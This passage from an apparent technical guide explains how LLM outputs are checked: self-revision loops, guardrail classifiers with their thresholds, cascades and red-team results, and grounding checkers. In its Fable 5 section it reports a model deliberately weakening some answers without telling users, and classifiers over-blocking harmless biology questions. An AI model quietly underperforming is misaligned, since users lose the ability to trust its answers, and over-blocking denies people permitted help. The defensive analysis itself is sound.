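In a revision loop, a model writes an answer, a critic lists its faults, and the model writes a new version. The simplest form uses one model for every step. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the group that tested rule-based answer checkers) asked whether this works when the model gets no outside information. They prompted models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

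| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two | Revised only if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction with this set-up. It has no practical use, because anyone who already has the answers doesn't need the model. Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions per test, so its two-point drop on CommonSenseQA is only four questions. The GPT-3.5 figures come from the full tests.

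A short calculation shows why revision so easily does harm. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is

p + (1 − p)r − pb

so revision helps only if r/b is greater than p/(1 − p). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, p/(1 − p) is 0.955/0.045, or about 21. If revision spoils just 1% of the right answers, it has to repair 21% of the wrong ones to break even. The answer key sets b to zero, which is why revision looked so good with it. The better the generator, the more reliably the critic has to leave correct answers alone.

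Huang and colleagues found two other reasons for inflated results. One study had compared a debate between copies of a model with a vote over fewer answers than the debate produced. Three copies debating over two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In another study, the request for criticism explained the task better than the original prompt did. With a clearer original prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

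*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion and argues that self-correction works at temperature zero with a prompt that does not suggest the answer is wrong. Those two conditions can't be enough, since accuracy still fell when Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero with a prompt saying that the answer might be correct or incorrect. The 2024 paper concentrates on a few models and CommonSenseQA, and reports no error bars.

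### What training and tools have changed

The models that Huang and colleagues tested are several generations old, and newer ones often correct themselves before they finish an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models often recovered, even without special training in reasoning. An inserted error may be easier to notice than one the model made itself, so the result does not show that models catch their own mistakes equally well.

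Developers can also train a model directly to judge its own work, as DeepSeek did with its proof-writing model. DeepSeek also trained a separate verifier for that system, so the results don't show what a model can do alone.

Tools make a more fundamental difference because they supply information the model did not have. If a critic claims that a function crashes on a certain input, an agent can run the function on that input. The model then has a reason to revise the code if the test fails and to keep it if the test passes, much as the answer key gave the model a reason in Huang and colleagues' work. The test can still be wrong or incomplete, so b falls but does not reach zero.

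Even correct criticism does not guarantee a correct revision. When Zhang, Ruan and colleagues built their benchmark, they gave a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the human reviewers' comments on 481 issues. The agent's code passed the corresponding test for only 234 of them. Some of the failures were probably valid fixes that differed from what the test required. The benchmark kept only the 234 successes, so human reviewers score 100% on it by design.

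The computation used for critique and revision could instead be used in other ways to improve an answer. Saunders and colleagues found that large models improved their summaries when they had a good critique to work from, while small models did not. But asking for eight improved versions without a critique and keeping the best one seemed to work at least as well. Written criticism may therefore be unnecessary if the only goal is a better answer. It is more useful when a person also needs to see what was wrong.

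### Faults that critics miss

A critic that comments on quoted passages has nothing to quote when the fault is an omission. If the online shop's assistant tells a customer that she can return her shoes but leaves out that they must be unworn, every sentence in the reply may be true. The critic can notice the omission only if it has the policy to compare with the reply. Saunders and colleagues' critic always had the source text, and most of its comments concerned missing content. Code reviewers often point out missing tests, which almost any project should have, but they are much weaker on requirements specific to one project.

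Other faults depend on facts that are in neither the output nor the critic's training. In one of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' examples, a human reviewer asked for a different way of detecting Google's Colab service because the rest of the project already used it. A critic given only the change lacks this information. Across the benchmark, the tools covered only 7.9% to 27.0% of human concerns about maintainability, a category that includes such conventions. Writing the conventions down and giving them to the critic should help. The shop could likewise give its critic the current returns policy.

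Large outputs are harder to review. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found that a combined measure of precision and coverage was nearly 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because the tools missed more. Anthropic's figure of 7.5 findings per large change doesn't show how thorough the reviews were, because it leaves out the bugs that remained.

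Some faults also get through after the critic has found them. On GitHub, more than half of the pull requests that a bot had reviewed showed no human activity afterwards, and the record doesn't show whether developers had read the comments. The 75.5% precision figure excludes these pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

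## Guardrail classifiers: testing outputs against a content policy

Some outputs should not reach a user even if they are accurate, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus or, more ordinarily, another customer's home address. A guardrail classifier tests whether a prompt or an output complies with a stated policy, not whether it is true, so it would correctly pass the shop assistant's outdated return limit of 60 days. The shop could add a rule against false statements, but the classifier would then need a way to identify them.

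### From a written policy to an action

A guardrail starts with a written policy. Anthropic has published the cybersecurity policy for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The policy sorts requests into four groups. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Group | Example | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
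| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

The two middle groups are the hard ones to classify, because a hired tester and a criminal may send the same request and the text doesn't show which of them wrote it.

The next step is to collect training examples. Few developers have thousands of real violations to train on, so they often have an LLM write examples from the policy. These must include both harmful and harmless text on the same topics. If all the harmful examples mention viruses and none of the harmless ones do, the classifier can learn to flag the word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier for prompts, addresses this with a policy of 2,940 subcategories, in which every harmful subcategory has a harmless twin with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose.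 For example, a request for a fake bank email might be paired with a request to teach staff how to recognise one.

The trained classifier returns a probability that the text breaks the policy and flags the text if that probability exceeds a threshold. Developers often set the threshold on ordinary traffic. For example, Anthropic's researchers chose thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the 100th highest probability. This directly limits false rejections, here the harmless texts that the classifier blocks, but the developer still has to measure how many violations fall below the threshold.

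After the verdict, the system can block the output, have the generator rewrite it, hand the request to another model or send it to a person. If the shop's assistant includes another customer's address in a reply, a rewrite without the address is probably best. Handing the request to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. If users see a reply while the generator is still writing it, the classifier has to judge unfinished text and can only stop the part they haven't seen yet.

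### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

Many open guardrail models are trained on a single policy. The best known are Meta's Llama Guard models, which began with six categories of harm and later adopted 13 from the industry group MLCommons, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). *TRACE* (2026) lists versions from 2023 to 2025 with 1 to 12 billion parameters, none of which supports user-defined categories. If the shop wants to stop its assistant from disparaging a competitor, it will probably find no category for that and would have to train its own model.

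With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the shop could write the rule and include it in the prompt. The model reads the policy and the text, reasons about them, and returns a verdict in whatever format the policy asks for. OpenAI offers it in two sizes, with 21 and 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts:

1. Instructions on what to do and how to answer.
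2. Definitions of the key terms.
3. Criteria for what breaks the policy and what does not.
4. Four to six short examples close to the line, from both sides of it.

Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Checking several policies at once makes it slightly less accurate. According to the guide, a classifier trained on thousands of examples is faster and cheaper, and will probably do better on its particular task. A policy supplied at run time is therefore most useful for rules that are new, change often or apply to too little traffic to justify training a classifier.

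The written reasoning lets a moderator see which rule the model applied, but the verdict doesn't always follow from it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that guardrail models sometimes describe a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", or find nothing wrong and answer "unsafe". A system that reads only the final label would miss the contradiction.

Long policies with exceptions are also difficult for much larger models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could identify which rules in a policy each of 1,000 conversations broke. In the easiest version, a model could judge every rule separately. The next version added exceptions and conditions. For example, a shop's policy might forbid giving out order details unless the customer has confirmed her email address, and require another check if the delivery address has changed. In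 the hardest version, the policy was rewritten in invented terms that the model had to learn from the prompt. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases in the easiest version, 35.3% in the next and 12.9% in the hardest.

These figures overstate the problem for most guardrails because they require a model to judge every rule in a policy correctly. Policies had about 20 rules on average, and a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in only 54% of cases. A result of 12.9% corresponds to about 90% per rule. A guardrail that only blocks or allows doesn't need the complete list. But the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% suggests that a developer should write out exceptions sparingly and test each one.

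### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million exchanges then divide as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Passed | 5 | 998,900 | 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,095 flags are right, or about 9%, even though the classifier is excellent by the standards of the checkers in earlier sections. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, compared with a factor of 3 for the imaginary answer checker. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 10.5.

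Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100, that share would rise from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it instead flagged 0.01% of harmless exchanges rather than 0.1%, the share would rise from 8.7% to almost half.

HaloGuard's developers report that the smaller of their two models misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. At these rates, only about 1 in 480 flags in the example would be correct. The share would probably be higher in real traffic, because benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that look harmful, while most people's questions are clearly harmless. A benchmark's false rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many users will have harmless prompts rejected.

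A developer has to consider how often flags are wrong when choosing how to respond to them. Closing an account after one flag would punish ten innocent people for every guilty one. Sending the flagged request to a weaker model does much less harm when the flag is wrong. Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence, but multiplying the odds of guilt by 950 for each flag would overstate that evidence, because a biology student may trigger the same false alarm every day.

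The 95% catch rate also describes a single attempt. Someone who makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Tests with persistent human attackers are therefore a better measure of how well a guardrail prevents serious misuse than its catch rate on a fixed list of prompts.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its guardrail against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Constitution" is Anthropic's name for the written policy from which an LLM generates the training examples. The 2025 design had separate classifiers for prompts and outputs, so the output classifier never saw the prompt. A reply such as "mix the two and leave them overnight" is harmless in a bread recipe but dangerous advice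 about some cleaning products, and the reply alone doesn't show which it is.

The new exchange classifier reads the output together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then reassesses the exchange every few tokens as the generator writes. In Anthropic's set-up, it used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model read the outputs.

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The small one reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them on, and only the large one can refuse. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the small one about a third of that, the two together cost

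1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units

per exchange, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total. A false alarm at the first stage costs only a second reading, so its threshold can be low. It has to be low, because the large classifier never sees what the small one misses. This version used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the large classifier's cost by a factor of three, so the two stages themselves account for the smaller part of the saving.

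In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. Like the probes that detect wrong answers, it uses the activations that the generator computes anyway. At each token t it calculates

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

where aₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are weights learned in training. The paper estimates that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

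A probe that classifies the text at every token has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm in one long reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logit (the score before σ is applied) over 16 tokens in training, and use a similar running average in deployment. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, that token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit of −1.4 gives 20%.

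Training has a related difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to call those harmful as well. The researchers instead weight each token's share of the training loss by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t and the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. With scores of −2, 0 and 3, the last token gets about 95% of the weight. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal, which is appropriate, since one flag stops the whole reply.

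When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination caught more attacks than either did alone. The large classifier had fewer mistakes in common with the probe than with the small classifier, probably because the probe works from the generator's internals instead of the text. It also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

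The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computation | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
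| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, where the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The paper compares this rate with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. But the version of that older design in the table refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps better training or different traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation.

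The 0.05% also includes an unknown number of correct refusals. If 1 exchange in 10,000 (0.01%) were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

The security results are encouraging but rest on very few events. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no single attack that worked on all eight questions. If the final system were as vulnerable as the intermediate two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none about half the time, so we can't tell from this test which of the two is safer. There is better evidence that the new approach helps: the three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. This comparison is also imperfect, because the guarded models and some of the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Expert testers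 outside the reward programme also found ways past the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort.

### A deliberately wide margin: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this class. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers that detect dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology and send them to a weaker Claude model.

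Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company intentionally sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests, arguing that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

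The margin soon affected users asking harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch made the system switch to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

Another safeguard caused much more anger, although Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. When a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Critics objected that a tool should either do what they ask or openly refuse, Fortune (2026) reported. Within two days, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that users could see when it was weakening an answer. Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Secrecy also causes practical problems, because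 users can't report false rejections they can't see and may trust the weakened answers.

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

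Anthropic later made the biology classifier less restrictive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the policy to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually pass the classifier, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5.

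If the test requests were the same before and after, the new classifier passes at least 850 of every 1,000 biology requests that the old one diverted. The original margin therefore consisted mostly of requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable, unless the new classifier misses much more harmful content. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no error rate. A developer can always reduce false rejections by raising the threshold, but this lets more harmful content through. Rewriting the policy and retraining can avoid that tradeoff, but confirming that they did requires measuring both error rates.

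Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those blocked by the biology classifier, to discourage coordinated attacks. Users can therefore be charged for a request that was blocked by mistake, in addition to missing out on a better answer.

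### Unfamiliar prompts and other languages

Developers of guardrail models usually report results on public benchmarks, which may resemble the models' training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open models on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop of the ten, from 91.0% correct on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

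The two sets are not directly comparable, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were harmless. A model that passes nearly everything will do much better on the public set for that reason alone. Young's totals allow a fairer comparison of how many harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how each model judged the 10 harmless new prompts.

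| Model | Correct, public | Correct, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best models did catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3, however, caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes entirely from the different mix of prompts. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but the new prompts were also less explicit and may have been harder. Some may not deserve a refusal. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering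 (tricking people into giving away access), which many policies would allow.

Results for the same guardrail also vary greatly between public benchmarks. Wang, Chu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama Guard 3 scored 98.9 when classifying prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but 53.1 on prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real conversations. A single benchmark score is evidently a poor predictor of how a guardrail will perform in a particular product.

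Other languages are a further difficulty. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions by 155 experts, such as health workers, teachers and lawyers, in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote a local policy for each question, and other LLMs wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. Google Translate then put the policies and conversations into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores.

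| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, a general model | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard do badly even in English, mainly because they apply their own categories, and a conversation can break a local rule about medical advice without falling into any of them. Their low scores reflect this mismatch and don't show that the models are bad at detecting what they were built to detect. For the models that read the policy, the drop in scores from English to African languages is more useful. Special training for safety made little difference, since the general model of the same size scored within about three points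 of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B everywhere and slightly higher in English.

Some of the loss may come from poor machine translation, although Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst translations. The translated policies were of lower quality than the translated conversations, which may be why gpt-oss-safeguard did better with the policy in English. The larger version's score of 52.0 is especially poor, because a classifier that flags every conversation would score 67 if half of them break the policy, as the design of the test suggests.

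## Classifiers that test whether an output is supported by a source

Whereas a guardrail classifier compares an output with a policy, a grounding checker compares it with a source text, such as the returns page that the shop's assistant retrieved, and decides whether the text supports the output's claims. Researchers often call an unsupported statement a hallucination, but they use the word in two senses. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, whether a given source supports a statement, from factuality, whether the statement is true. Grounding checkers test faithfulness. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage says that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful.

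### From a reply to a verdict

A full check has four steps:

1. Split the output into single claims.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim.
3. Classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Combine the verdicts.

Suppose the shop's page reads, "Customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days. They pay the return postage." The assistant writes, "You can return unworn shoes within 30 days, and return postage is free."

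| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days | First sentence | Supported |
| Return postage is free | Second sentence | Contradicted |

If the page did not mention postage, the second claim would be "not addressed". Many checkers merge the last two verdicts into "unsupported", because the shop should not send the reply in either case.

The strictest way to combine the verdicts is to reject the whole reply if any claim fails. *HalluScan* (2026) instead computes a score:

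faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The example scores 0.5. A longer reply with 19 correct claims and one invented refund amount would score 0.95, even though the invented amount could cost the shop money. The strict rule can be too harsh, because small error rates add up over many claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will reject 45% of fully supported texts with 30 claims. Even short texts can contain that many, and *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 claims each.

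Some claims also require the checker to combine several sentences. In one example, a summary reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems on forces beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the source, an expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. One of the summary's four claims, that experts disagree about the weather, therefore has no support.

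Splitting sentences into single claims before checking them seems to do little for accuracy. When Tang and colleagues did this with GPT-4, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points and the cost doubled. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements accepted and the share of unsupported ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The balanced accuracy of their own best model fell by 1.4 points. Splitting is still useful for showing which part of a sentence is unsupported.

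### Small models, guardrails and judges

MiniCheck is a family of small models that read a document and a sentence and score whether the document supports the sentence. To train them, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences combined. GPT-4 then wrote versions with one of those sentences missing. The same claim is supported by one document and unsupported by a very similar one, so the model can't learn to rely on shared vocabulary. The best version, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7% on a collection of existing benchmarks, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

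Vectara, a company that builds retrieval systems for businesses, offers a similar classifier called HHEM, whose open version has only 110 million parameters. LettuceDetect, described in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), classifies every token, so it can mark which words are unsupported. Some guardrail models, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, have a grounding category alongside their categories of harm. Granite Guardian's results on harmful prompts in the previous section don't measure how well it compares a reply with a source.

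A developer can also prompt an LLM judge, in which case the prompt's wording determines what counts as an error. The judge's prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) requires the supplied passage or earlier conversation to support every factual claim, so new facts from the model's own knowledge count as hallucinations even if they are true. The judge in *HalluScan* assesses claims against the source and general knowledge together, so it may accept a true claim that the source lacks, and its scores are not comparable with the first judge's.

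### How often they err

The most recent independent test, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which return only a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts. The grounding part used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a set of summaries, answers and business descriptions in which people marked the unsupported content. The last two columns below apply the error rates to 1,000 replies, 100 of which contain something unsupported.

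| Checker | Bad responses accepted | Good responses rejected | Balanced accuracy | Bad replies released | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 32 | 29 |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 21 | 130 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 6 | 259 |

The three checkers have nearly the same balanced accuracy but would affect the shop very differently. With GPT-6 Sol, almost no bad replies would reach customers, but staff would have to handle about 350 flagged replies in every 1,000. Perplexity Decider would reduce that to fewer than 100 but let a third of the bad replies through. It also cost less than a hundredth as much.

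Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, and it might do better if it could reason in writing first. A developer can't easily make it more lenient by changing the threshold, because across all the kinds of error in the study, 88% of its verdicts had a probability of at least 90%, as did 69% of its wrong verdicts. The responses in RAGTruth come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and newer models may make errors that are harder to spot.

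Small checkers have more trouble when a claim depends on several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, whose prompt included nine worked examples. The paper scored both models by F1, averaged over the two verdicts.

| Test items | MiniCheck 7B | o1 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly summaries and answers (AggreFact) | 82.0 | 85.4 |
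| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Claims that combine several documents (Hover) | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| Complex claims, including ones about tables (CoverBench) | 59.3 | 75.1 |

Extra training can narrow the gap. Another small model rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench after Seo and colleagues added synthetic training examples that require several steps of reasoning. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 still struggles to name the exact kind of error.

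The labels in these benchmarks are unreliable. Of the 1,749 items that Seo and colleagues collected, 117 had a wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The label for one ambiguous item depended on whether readers should be expected to know that the Red Devils are Manchester United. After the corrections, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. People re-examined only items where at least one LLM had disagreed with the label, so mistakes that the LLMs shared with the annotators remain.

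### Hard cases and a vendor's leaderboard

*FaithBench* contains 660 summaries by ten LLMs, labelled by human annotators. The detectors that Bao and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the reason is that the summaries come from articles on which popular detectors often disagreed. When four detectors split two against two, exactly half are wrong, so choosing such cases pushes their average accuracy towards 50%, however good they are elsewhere. This can't explain all the low scores, since MiniCheck wasn't used in the selection and its best version still scored only 55%.

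In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges on *FaithBench*, leaving out the borderline cases. The best ordinary judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 68.8%. GPT-4o, given the same prompt for both datasets, scored 85.1% on summaries from RAGTruth and 62.5% on *FaithBench*.

Their own method, FaithJudge, did much better on these cases. Before o3-mini judges a new summary, FaithJudge shows it other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. It caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and passed 176 of 203 good ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. The method is useful for comparing generators on a fixed set of articles, but it would not help the shop with a page that nobody has annotated.

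Vectara publishes a leaderboard of over 130 LLMs, ranked by how often HHEM flags their summaries. The rates include HHEM's errors as well as the generators', so they are best read as the company's claims. Tamber and colleagues, several of them from Vectara, compared the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with the human labels in *FaithBench*. Of the 45 pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order to the human labels, and FaithJudge put 6. The comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage because it was one of the detectors used to select the articles. Tamber and colleagues also point out that a model could avoid hallucinations altogether by copying the article.

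### Supported is not the same as true

Even a perfect grounding checker would pass the assistant's outdated 60-day limit, because last year's page supports it. The shop has to remove the old page or give the checker the current one.

The reverse error is to reject a true statement because the source doesn't contain it. If the assistant adds that most post offices close on Sundays, a strict checker will reject the reply. *FaithBench* labels such additions "benign", and they were the worst fault in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries. FaithJudge flagged 34 of 84 benign summaries, so developers can expect inconsistent verdicts unless they specify in the prompt whether such additions are allowed.

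Mistakes in splitting can cause wrong verdicts. If the splitter turns "Members can return shoes free of charge" into "Returns are free", the checker rejects a claim that the assistant never made. Other sentences, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", lose their meaning when they stand alone. Seo and colleagues discarded that statement, and they removed about 42% of the examples they had collected because an LLM judged the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify by itself. Rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone did not improve accuracy for Tang and colleagues, but they still expect it to matter when the system has to search for the evidence.

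Retrieval errors can also make the classifier's verdict wrong. If the search misses the right passage, a supported claim looks unaddressed, and if it returns the rules for another product, a false claim can look supported. TruLens, a tool that *GSAR* (2026) describes, therefore scores the relevance of the retrieved text separately from the grounding of the answer.

An omission, such as leaving out the condition that the shoes must be unworn, gives the checker no claim to test. Misleading emphasis can also pass, since a summary of ten reviews that mentions only the two good ones may contain nothing false. To find an omission, the checker would have to list the important points in the source and look for each one in the reply. LLM judges may not be good at this. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from chains of reasoning and asked judges to score how complete the chains were. The scores correlated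 only weakly with the deletions, at 0.331 at best. Missing conditions in a customer reply may be easier to notice, especially if the shop lists the ones that every reply must include.

### Checking citations

Citing a document adds a second claim, that the document supports the statement. A working link shows only that the document exists. The checker has to open the document and compare the statement with its text alone, because support from another document does not make the citation correct.

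Tang and colleagues' benchmark includes three sets that test this or something close to it. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Statements | GPT-4 | Best MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences and their cited pages (WiCE) | 80.4% | 72.2% |
| Search engines' answers and their sources (ClaimVerify) | 67.6% | 74.6% |
| Answers to experts' questions and their evidence (ExpertQA) | 59.2% | 59.0% |

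These are 2024 models, and the low scores on ExpertQA may be due as much to problems with the labels as to mistakes by the checkers. Seo and colleagues examined 50 ExpertQA statements labelled unsupported and found that at least 21 were supported or ambiguous.

### Searching the open web

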